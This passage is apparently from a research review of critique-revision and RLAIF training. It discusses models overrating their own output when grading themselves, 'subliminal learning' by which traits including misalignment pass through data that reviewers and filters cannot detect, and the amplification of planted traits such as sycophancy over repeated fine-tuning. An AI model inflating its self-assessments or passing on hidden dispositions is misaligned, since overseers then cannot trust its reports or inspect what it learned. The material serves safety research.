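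Abliteration complicates the comparison between model families. It lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement by 20 points, to near chance, but barely affected the Llama-based models. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, though it could still classify many harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Some of the difference between critics may therefore come from this damage. Either way, a change to the model's dispositions may have carried over into its critiques, and the written instructions did not correct for it.

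### Models that grade their own work

A critic can also follow its own inclinations by favouring its own output. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) measured this bias in six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA2-7B. Each model wrote an answer, then scored it, gave feedback and refined it for up to ten rounds. The loop accepted a refinement only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The tasks were translating into English from four less widely used languages, writing a text that contained about 30 given concepts, and solving maths problems.

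Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average gap between the model's score and the true quality:

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[ŝᵢ] − sᵢ)

where ŝᵢ is the model's score for its own answer i, sᵢ is the answer's true score and n is the number of answers. A positive value means that the model overrates itself. Because large errors in one direction can cancel many small ones in the other, they also report *distance skewness*, which is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and approaches 1 as they become one-sided.

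Translation scores ran from 0 (perfect) to −25, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. The researchers mostly estimated true quality with an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. As a check, a graduate student scored a sample of 50 translations from Yoruba, and the results showed the same pattern.

| Model | Bias at first answer | Bias after ten refinements | Skewness at first answer | Skewness after ten refinements |
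|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The translations did not measurably improve, so the bias grew because the models gave themselves higher scores for work of the same quality. In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as being about four rats. Two refinements changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but didn't correct the mistranslation. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0.

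For three of the models, refinement made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by another automatic metric. Self-feedback can therefore change the style of an answer without correcting the fault it was meant to fix.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models prefer their own style. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini to paraphrase, without trying to improve, 100 translations from a separate translation system. Before paraphrasing, GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the translations. Afterwards, all three models' bias rose, because the quality had fallen and the models mistook the paraphrases for improvements. This could reflect a preference for their own wording or for fluent text from any source. Having each model score the others' paraphrases would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers leave bias between models to later work.

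They found a similar increase when a model generated several translations and kept the one it scored highest. For LLaMA2-7B, the bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Some of this rise would occur with any noisy grader, since the highest-scoring answer tends to be one that the grader has overrated. The researchers expect training on the selected answers to increase the bias further, but they did not train any models.

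The original critique-revision recipe keeps every revision, whether or not the model would rate it as better, so self-bias would have to act through the critique. For example, the critic might fail to flag a pet phrase because the model itself often uses it. Xu and colleagues did not measure such traits.

Later work suggests that models are not always lenient with themselves. Bell and colleagues found that self-evaluation tended to flag violations that an independent judge, GPT-4.1, did not flag. But Chacón Menke and Phan found that Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 overlooked plainly harmful answers. A critic's leniency seems to depend on the model and on what it is judging, so a developer can't assume in advance whether it will be too strict or too lenient.

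### The latent value hypothesis

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) offers a theory of how a constitution combines with a model's existing inclinations. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the stage of Constitutional AI in which a model chooses between pairs of answers. Young asks how a model can improve by training on its own choices, which add no new information. Young's *latent value hypothesis* is that pretraining has already encoded human values in the model's internal representations, but the model makes little use of them when it generates ordinary text. On this account, a constitution leads the model to use those values when it judges answers, and training then connects those judgements to what it writes.

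The formal version represents each prompt x and answer y by a list of numbers, the vector h(x, y). Values and tendencies correspond to directions in the same space, and the inner product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an answer points in direction v. Young assumes that

true safety = ⟨h(x, y), v*⟩ + noise

log P₀(y|x) = ⟨h(x, y), w⟩ + g(x)

P(the model prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(⟨h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂), v꜀⟩)

Here P₀ is the model before training, w is the direction that its ordinary answers favour and v* is the direction of true safety. The constitution selects the direction v꜀, which may or may not be close to v*. The term g(x) keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and σ is the same squeezing function as in DPO. If DPO training on these preferences reaches its optimum, the new model satisfies

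log P₁(y|x) = ⟨h(x, y), w + λv꜀⟩ + g′(x)

where λ = 1/β, so a smaller β allows a larger change, and g′ plays the same role as g. Training adds the constitution's direction to the model's old one and leaves w in place. The model's default habits therefore persist, except where v꜀ pushes them up or down.

Young extends the model to several values at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The same algebra applies to an unstated trait, provided that it corresponds to some direction u. For small λ, the trait's average strength changes by approximately

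λ⟨Σv꜀, u⟩

where Σ is the covariance matrix of h in the model's ordinary answers. This equals λ times the covariance between the trait and whatever the constitution rewards. A trait grows if it tends to occur in answers that the constitution favours, and shrinks if it tends to occur in answers that the constitution disfavours.

One of Young's examples has two dimensions, with true safety at (1, 0) and the constitution at (0.95, 0.31). Suppose the second dimension is flattery, which the constitution never mentions, and both dimensions have variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, safety rises by 0.95λ and flattery by 0.31λ. If safer answers also tend to be more flattering, with a correlation of 0.5, flattery rises by 0.79λ. With a correlation of −0.5, it falls by 0.17λ. Even a constitution that pointed exactly at safety would raise flattery by 0.5λ with the positive correlation.

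In Young's model, a strong habit doesn't grow just because it is strong, whereas in iterated learning, chains of learners move towards the habits with the highest prior. Young also considers repeated rounds, but doesn't analyse them fully. If the constitution selects the same direction, v꜀, every time, the model's overall direction approaches v꜀, so its original habits matter less and any bias in v꜀ matters more. If training changes which direction the constitution selects, the model could drift, perhaps harmfully.

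The theory concerns preference labels, and its results don't necessarily carry over to revisions. A reviser can add something new, such as the lesson about productive members of society, while a judge can only choose between existing answers. The same algebra would describe training on revisions if the critique context changed the model's distribution only by favouring the direction v꜀, but this is unlikely to hold exactly because the context also contains the first answer and the worked examples. DPO also tends to cancel habits common to both answers, which supervised training on revisions doesn't. The theory may therefore understate how much critique-revision training can change an unstated trait.

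Young reports no new experiments and acknowledges that the theory cannot predict which direction a given text will select. The abliteration results indirectly support, to some extent, the idea that judging and generating are separate abilities, because the Llama-based models could still recognise and correct many harmful answers after losing their tendency to refuse. But Qwen2.5's moral judgement deteriorated along with its refusals, so the two abilities may be much more separate in some models than in others.

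### What explicit principles and filters can fix

If the model falls back on its own habits where a principle leaves room for interpretation, a developer can try writing more specific principles. Bell and colleagues show that specific principles can have a strong effect on training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of its own answers, revised under the twelve-principle constitution, whose principles include gentle humour, postcolonial critique and considering consequences for seven generations. Without the constitution in the prompt, the original model scored 1.68 out of 5 for following the principles, and the fine-tuned model scored 4.60.

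The judge, GPT-4.1, is from the same model family, and the researchers suspect that it favours answers that explicitly list each principle. But a rise of almost three points is hard to explain as a quirk of the judge, and the original model wasn't following these principles by default. The researchers did not measure whether traits that the principles don't mention also changed.

Naming an unwanted trait can also help. When the reinforcement learning stage made models harsh and accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage such answers. The answers seemed to improve, although the team did not quantify the change. But Young warns that a principle in favour of "authenticity", or against being "preachy", might unintentionally select a direction that makes a model less safe.

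Another option is to have a separate model judge the answer. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini feedback from a model that could see a reference translation. The feedback identified the errors and their severity, but not how to fix them. Self-bias fell and the translations improved steadily. This shows that accurate outside feedback helps, but the method is hard to copy because most questions that a constitution covers have no reference answer. Using a larger model also helped. LLaMA2-70B's bias levelled off after about five rounds, while that of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept growing.

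A filter may be less reliable when the trained model runs it. When Bell and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models through the critique-and-revision process again, the results could be worse than with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name, so answers that followed them only superficially passed the self-evaluation step. If so, training on revisions can weaken the check that later revisions depend on.

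Zhang avoids that problem by using a different model to filter the revisions. This should work well for habits that are easy to spot, such as emojis or a stock phrase. But someone has to know which habit to look for, and it has to be visible in the text.

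## Can revised answers carry traits that a reader cannot see in them?

A filter can remove a trait from revised answers only if someone can find it there. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) that a model passed its preference for owls to a copy of itself through lists of numbers in which nobody could find the trait. If revisions can carry traits in the same way, a developer could read every training example, find nothing wrong and still pass an unwanted trait to the next model.

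### How a love of owls passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues give an ordinary assistant a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves owls. They then ask this model, the teacher, to continue short sequences of numbers. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, gives a typical request from a later replication. The request lists 796, 689 and 494 and asks for up to ten more numbers, one per line, with no other text.

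The researchers keep only the replies that match a strict number format, which excludes any words about owls. They then fine-tune the original assistant, without the system prompt, on the remaining requests and replies to produce the student. To test the student, they ask it many questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the owl.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the published paper, reports that in the main GPT-4.1 result, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The control is needed because fine-tuning on almost any data can disturb a model's preferences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even data from a teacher with no preference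 can shift a trait's probability, and that its starting probability strongly predicts how unstable the trait will be.

The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasons through maths problems, and a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment in the same way. Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filter had missed some references to the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, put many examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could identify the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

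The data also had little effect on unrelated models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers contained a hint about owls that any capable model could decode, the Qwen student should have picked it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### A theorem about one small step

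Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a student and teacher share an initialization, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

A simplified calculation for sampled text shows why. Let θ be the student's starting weights and θ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is small. Write g(y) for the gradient ∇ log p(y) at the student's weights. If the student trains on the teacher's answers, its average update points along

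E_T[g(y)] ≈ E_S[g(y)] + E_S[g(y) · (g(y)·Δ)]

where E_T averages over the answers the teacher writes and E_S over the answers the student would write. The first term on the right is the average update for a model that imitates itself, which is zero. The overlap between the update and Δ is therefore

Δ · E_T[g(y)] ≈ E_S[(g(y)·Δ)²] ≥ 0

On average, the student's training step moves its weights partly towards the teacher's, because the overlap between that step and the teacher's change in weights is a square and can't be negative. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on answers to the training prompts. A change that makes a teacher prefer owls will almost always alter its number sequences slightly too, so a student that learns to reproduce those alterations also moves partly towards preferring owls.

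The calculation has two limits that matter for critique-revision training. A teacher usually differs from the student in many ways, so a step towards the teacher overall can still move the student away from it on one trait. The argument also holds only close to the shared starting weights, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that doesn't guarantee anything about later steps. As a teacher moves further from those weights, its outputs at first carry a clearer signal, but the student may then recover a smaller fraction of the change.

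Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first step, using an experiment devised by Cloud and colleagues. A small network had ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, where guessing would give about 10 per cent.

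At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the update that would have improved its digit recognition most. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction), but the overlap was positive on 78 per cent of steps. When the researchers removed the overlapping part of each update, digit recognition fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. A very small overlap can therefore add up to a large effect. However, the student was a tiny network trained on the teacher's exact output values, whereas language models in critique-revision training are trained only on sampled text.

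### What the theorem predicts for critique-revision training

If the same checkpoint writes the revisions and learns from them, Δ is zero and the theorem makes no prediction. In the original recipe, an RLHF model probably writes the revisions, and the pretrained model it was trained from learns from them. Δ then contains everything that RLHF changed, and the theorem predicts that the learner will acquire some of those changes even from revisions that don't show them. The prediction is only approximate, because the theorem relies on small steps and RLHF may move a model too far. It also applies to the unrevised helpfulness answers in the training set, so a developer could not prevent the transfer by improving the critiques.

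Neither case gives a reason to expect amplification. The theorem describes a learner moving towards the writer, and the learner can acquire the writer's traits this way without showing them more strongly than the writer does.

The theorem also does not explain Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, in which a prompted teacher passes its preference for owls to a student that starts with the same weights, so Δ is zero. The two differ in the system prompt. Without it, the teacher is just the original assistant, which has a weaker preference for owls than the trained student. By that measure the trait has grown, but only because the prompt supplied it.

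Critique-revision training with a single checkpoint has the same structure, with the critique context in place of the owl prompt. If the revisions can carry hidden traits, they should be traits that this context brings out. None of the subliminal learning experiments described here used a critique as the teacher's context, so the strength of this effect is unknown, though research on how the prompted version works gives some idea of what to expect.

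### One direction in the model's activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction. They find the vector for a cat-loving teacher by running the model on requests for numbers, with the cat prompt and with a neutral prompt, and averaging the difference in activations. For the student, they compare activations before and after fine-tuning in the same way. In the main experiments, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it, the student's vector grew steadily more similar to the teacher's during training. For students trained on neutral data, the similarity stayed around 0.1.

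Blank and colleagues intervened on both models to test whether the vector causes the transfer, since similarity alone doesn't show that it does. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the cat prompt, a student trained on the teacher's numbers no longer acquired the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector, the student did acquire it. In the student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed over half of the acquired behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for all of the effect.

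They also suggest that some traits fail to transfer because the model can't easily be steered towards them. They steered Qwen with the vectors for 16 animals and compared how strongly each vector changed its stated preference for that animal with how much a student acquired the preference from numbers. The correlation was 0.75. Steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. A developer could run a similar check on critique-revision training before fine-tuning by measuring how the critique context shifts the model's activations, adding that shift to the model on ordinary prompts, and seeing which dispositions change. This check doesn't require the trait to show up in the revisions, but nobody has validated it for critiques.

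Blank and colleagues report similar results for code and for text that a teacher had paraphrased. Paraphrasing is closer to revision than listing numbers is, because a model that paraphrases or revises is rewriting existing text.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that steered teachers pass on their steering vectors, but they found no such vector in students of prompted teachers when they worked with Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A student of a teacher steered towards cats changed sharply along the steering direction at the layer where the researchers had steered the teacher. A student of a teacher prompted to love cats showed no such peak, even though it acquired the preference at least as well.

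Part of this disagreement may come from how each team built its vectors. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the cat-loving prompt itself. However, when Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained a new vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, that did not reproduce the preference either. They added the vector at a single layer, whereas a prompt changes activations at every layer, so a single vector may be too simple a description of what a prompt does. A simple description is even less likely to fit a critique context, which is longer and more varied than an animal prompt.

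The two teams do agree that the numbers carry no ordinary meaning. A cat lover might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, and any model that knew the saying could pick up the clue. To test whether such associations matter, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the signal, noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal. However, they tested only one kind of noise and caution that such connections may not drive the effect in an unmodified model.

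### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Many open-model experiments on subliminal learning train LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the adapter's rank, which limits how complex a change it can make to the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences from teachers with various favourite animals. When the teacher's favourite was the wolf, the student mentioned wolves in 1 per cent of its answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. For other animals, the rate also rose and then fell as rank increased, but it peaked at different ranks. Fine-tuning all the weights did not transfer the preferences.

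The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. The rank-32 student above was trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When tested with an empty system prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 13 per cent of answers. When Nief and colleagues instead trained a student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 98 per cent of answers under that prompt and in about 1 per cent under the Qwen prompt. Applying the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable way of passing on behaviour.

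Feng's post replies to Nief and colleagues, who had used one learning rate for every LoRA rank, although the best rate depends on the rank. When Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared. Low ranks picked up the preference from 10,000 examples, but high ranks and full fine-tuning still did not. With 250,000 examples, every rank acquired the preference, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the dataset grew towards a million. Repeating 10,000 examples for 40 epochs helped much less than training on 25,800 distinct examples for two epochs, so high-rank models seem to need more varied data and not only more training steps.

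Feng also found that DPO could transfer the preference with about 250,000 pairs. The preferred answer in each pair came from the prompted teacher and the rejected one from the unprompted model. Comparing two answers therefore doesn't remove a hidden trait if only one of them carries it.

Other studies also weigh against the claim that transfer requires LoRA, and against Blank and colleagues' claim that it requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the update size separately for each weight. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, still found transfer when they dropped either one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dropped both and found transfer in Pythia-160M, a small base model, using plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Blank and colleagues write that they tried to reproduce one such result and could not.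 Training settings clearly affect how strong the transfer is, but LoRA is not necessary for it.

The number of training examples matters for how far these results carry over to critique-revision training. If every revision went into the training set, Bai and colleagues used about a million examples, and Feng found transfer under full fine-tuning at that scale. The comparison is rough because a revised answer is much longer than a list of numbers and has a different purpose. A small replication that uses full fine-tuning on a few thousand revisions might miss an effect that appears at full scale.

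Nief and colleagues weakened the effect by giving the student different system prompts in training and testing. A developer who uses critique-revision training, however, wants the format in training to match the format in use, because otherwise the intended behaviour might not carry over either. The conditions that help a model learn the constitution therefore probably also help it learn hidden traits.

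Feng's results also suggest that counting answers can miss a trait early in training. In one run with full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples, the student almost never produced "cat" for the first thousand steps, but the probability it assigned to the word rose smoothly throughout. The sampling settings excluded unlikely words, so the change did not appear in the answers until "cat" became likely enough to be sampled. Researchers who find no change in the sampled answers after critique-revision training should check the probabilities too.

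### Neighbouring traits and unrelated models

Subliminal learning can strengthen other traits more than the one the teacher was given. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals, then measured how much the probability of each of the 30 answers had risen. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of these, a trait from the same group, such as the same family of colours, did so.

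These are gains in log-probability, which can be large for an answer that remains rare. But Zhao and Zhong found that other traits also often came out ahead when they ranked answers by final probability. In this setting, a prompt that names one preference can strengthen another that it never mentions. A constitution would have to do something similar to strengthen an unstated disposition. For instance, a critique that brings out caution might also bring out timidity, but this is only a guess, because animal and colour preferences are much simpler than dispositions like these.

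Zhao and Zhong also tested whether activation shifts predict which traits become stronger. They added each teacher prompt's shift to the untrained model at every layer and measured which answers became more likely. For students trained on sampled numbers, the correlation between these changes and the actual pattern of transfer ranged from 0.35 for trees to 0.80 for colours. This supports the idea that a prompt's effect on activations is part of what the student learns, but suggests that checking activations would be a rough guide at best.

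Even unrelated models can pick up some of the signal. Tang and colleagues trained many students on numbers from biased teachers, using small open models that differed in initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or architecture. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
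|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Cloud and colleagues' result still holds as a matter of degree, since transfer is much stronger when the student and teacher are the same model, but it is not always zero when they differ. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so transfer between different models may be weaker in practice. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled numbers, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Critique-revision training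 normally uses sampled text, so the table is the closer comparison.

### Visible traits, hidden traits and filters

If a model becomes more flattering after training on revisions that flatter the user, the cause need not be subliminal. Almost any model could learn to flatter from that text, and an ordinary filter can remove the flattery. A strict filter can even make a habit rarer than it was before training, because a model trained on revisions that omit one of its favored phrases becomes less likely to use that phrase.

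Some traits are harder to see but still affect the ordinary meaning of the text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how positive sentiment towards subjects such as Catholicism, New York City or Ronald Reagan can pass between model families through normal-looking text. This transfer suggests that the text has a slight slant that different models can learn. Each answer can look normal, but comparing thousands of answers with a neutral set might reveal the slant. Revised answers discuss people, choices and values, so they have far more room for such a slant than number sequences do.

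Number sequences can also differ in ways that a simple count would detect. Tang and colleagues measured how often the teacher's sequences began with each number, then drew random numbers at those rates. Pythia students trained on the random numbers still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original preference. OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must carry more of the signal in those models. A person reading the sequences would notice nothing, but a developer with a matching set of neutral data could spot the change in frequencies. In text, the equivalent would be small changes in how often a model uses common words.

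Removing suspicious examples is much less likely to work when the signal depends on quirks of one model's weights. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced much of the transfer to a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Masking these tokens during training suppressed the transfer. But finding them requires knowing what a teacher with another trait would have predicted, and a developer worried about an unknown disposition doesn't have that comparison.

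*Data attribution* methods, which estimate how much each part of the training data contributes to a behaviour, have not solved the problem either. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that, for most animals, one such method mostly picked out the divergence tokens. But training on the tokens that the methods ranked as least influential sometimes passed on the preference as strongly as training on a random selection. Hadley and Gultepe tried to detect the trait from the model's gradients on the data, which worked to some extent for steered teachers, especially in Gemma. It failed for prompted teachers, which are closer to critique-revision because a critique context is also a prompt.

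A developer can instead have an unrelated model rewrite the revisions, which may remove the specific word choices that carry the signal. Hadley and Gultepe cite Schrodi and colleagues as finding that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Zhang's use of GPT-4o-mini to clean up revisions may therefore also weaken it, although that model makes only limited repairs and may leave most of the wording intact. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found paraphrasing less consistent than *liminal training*, which penalises the student for moving away from its starting behaviour, most strongly early in training. In language models of up to eight billion parameters, liminal training greatly reduced the transfer of traits and kept much of the intended learning.

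Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training barely helped in their digit experiment, where it reduced accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent. Its penalty delayed the trait, which emerged as the penalty faded. In critique-revision training, the penalty would also slow the changes that the constitution is meant to produce, so a developer would have to test how much of the intended behaviour survives.

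Training an unrelated model on the same revisions would help distinguish visible traits from hidden ones. If it acquires the trait about as strongly as the related model does, the trait is probably visible in the text, and a better filter should help. If only the related model acquires it, the developer has reason to suspect a model-specific signal and should consider using a different model to write the revisions. The comparison is imperfect because models differ in how readily they learn any trait, and unrelated models can pick up a weak version of a hidden one. But without it, developers can't tell whether a change in a model trained on revised answers came from visible content or a hidden signal.

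## Do traits grow when a model is trained repeatedly on its own answers?

If a learner picks up a trait from the writer and then writes the next round's training data, the trait could grow with each round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, looked for this growth in models with up to 70 billion parameters. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits they introduced usually held steady or faded. Under preference training, the traits often grew, but only when each round continued from the previous round's weights.

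### Planting a trait and measuring it

Roe and colleagues chose seven traits: "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and misalignment, for which they used a dataset of reckless financial advice. In one "lucky" example, a user who is short of time is told that a "golden thread" will guide them. In a misaligned example, the advice is to put a whole work bonus into a single startup.

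To plant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of model-written examples. This seed model answered open-ended prompts about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. That copy's answers became the training data for the next fresh copy, and so on. In this restarted training, only the text passes from one round to the next.

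GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions per trait, from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The lucky questions include a user who has just found twenty dollars on the sidewalk. The researchers averaged over the scores that the judge considered likely, which makes the result less jumpy than a single sampled number. They counted a run as amplification if

max over j ≥ 4 of [ s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed) ] ≥ 15

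where s is the trait score, Mⱼ the model after round j and M_seed the seed model. They set the bar at 15 points to stay above the noise of the judge. In their own online summary, also titled *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, they describe the rise as sustained, but the formula needs only one late round to clear the bar. It would also miss a slow drift of five or ten points, which a developer might still care about.

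### Supervised fine-tuning rarely made a trait grow

The results depended on tiny differences in the amount of data. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 sampled answers per round, Qwen3-4B's lucky score rose, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger samples made the outcome more predictable but did not produce growth. The bliss score stayed roughly level when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 rounds.

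Roe and colleagues then reran settings in which a trait had grown, ten times each with new random seeds. When they started from the same seed model, the lucky trait grew again in none of the ten runs and sycophancy in five. When they also retrained the seed model, neither trait grew in any run. The table pools all their repeat runs, including those from other settings for the same traits.

| Trait | Runs with growth, same seed model | Runs with growth, retrained seed model |
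|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarted | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks. The hopelessness score rose from about 5 with 14 seed examples to about 40 with 16 and above 80 with 18. Because the score was so sensitive to the number of examples, a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. These runs therefore mostly show how hard it is to plant the trait twice. The middle column, where 36 of the 43 cases are hopelessness, is more relevant to a developer worried about a disposition that a model already has. Even that column probably overstates how common growth is, because the repeat runs concentrated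 on settings where the trait had grown before.

The steep curve may also explain why the small runs were so erratic. If a couple of examples can take a model from almost no trait to a strong one, a learner trained on 40 answers can easily overshoot the model that wrote them or miss the trait altogether. Training on hundreds of answers gives the learner a better chance of matching that model.

Roe and colleagues also ran the experiment with models writing free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate model-written text ending up in a pretraining corpus. Each document continued a neutral opening, such as a line about a teenager winning a science competition. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, Qwen3-32B became more misaligned or more blissful with 30 documents per round, but not with 50.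 The NVIDIA result is also hard to interpret, because the test questions and the judge measured general caution, not views about the company.

Starting each round from the last round's weights made little difference in either version. Hopelessness grew in some of these runs and collapsed in others, as it had in the restarted runs. The researchers also found no clear growth when they trained one model continuously on its own documents. The zero-gradient identity predicts roughly these results, whichever weights a round starts from.

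### Why preference training pushes in one direction

Roe and colleagues used DPO on Qwen3-4B for the preference experiments. In every round after the first, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model's weights, and that model also served as the reference model. The design imitates a company that keeps updating its assistant for users who always prefer the newest version.

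At the start of a round, the model in training equals the reference copy, so the average DPO update points along

E_latest[∇ log π(w)] − E_initial[∇ log π(l)]

where w is a preferred answer and l a rejected one. The first term is the latest model imitating itself, so it is zero (approximately, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.8). The second term is not zero, because the rejected answers come from a different model. If the latest model shows a trait with probability p and the initial model with probability p₀, the update raises the trait's log-odds in proportion to p − p₀.

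Suppose the initial model uses a pet phrase in 10 per cent of its answers and the latest model uses it in 20 per cent. The push is proportional to the difference, which is 0.1 here and 0.3 once the latest model reaches 40 per cent. It always points away from the initial model and gets stronger as the trait grows.

The traits grew across a wide range of settings. Bliss rose until it saturated, lucky rose in most configurations, misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. The online summary also lists sycophancy among the traits that grew, but the preference experiments in the paper cover only the other four. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model. In that setup, how strongly training pushes a trait up depends on how much the previous round raised it, so an early rise can sustain itself.

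When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. Scores rose in only one restarted configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset per round, and stopped rising after the second round. The researchers call restarting the cleanest defence they have evidence for, but say it is probably unrealistic because a company that restarted every time would lose its cumulative improvements.

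Restarting may also protect less than these runs suggest. If DPO training ran all the way to its optimum, and answers differed only in whether they showed the trait, its log-odds ℓⱼ after round j would satisfy

continued: ℓⱼ − ℓ₀ = (1 + 1/β) · (ℓⱼ₋₁ − ℓ₀)

restarted: ℓⱼ − ℓ₀ = (1/β) · (ℓⱼ₋₁ − ℓ₀)

where ℓ₀ is the initial model's log-odds. With β = 0.1, one round would multiply the gap by 11 in continued training and by 10 in restarted training, so both would amplify the trait enormously. Roe and colleagues' main runs made a single pass over at most 160 pairs at a low learning rate, and stopped far short of this optimum. Restarting probably worked because each round was too light to carry the learner past the writer. A company that trains harder in each round can't assume the same result.

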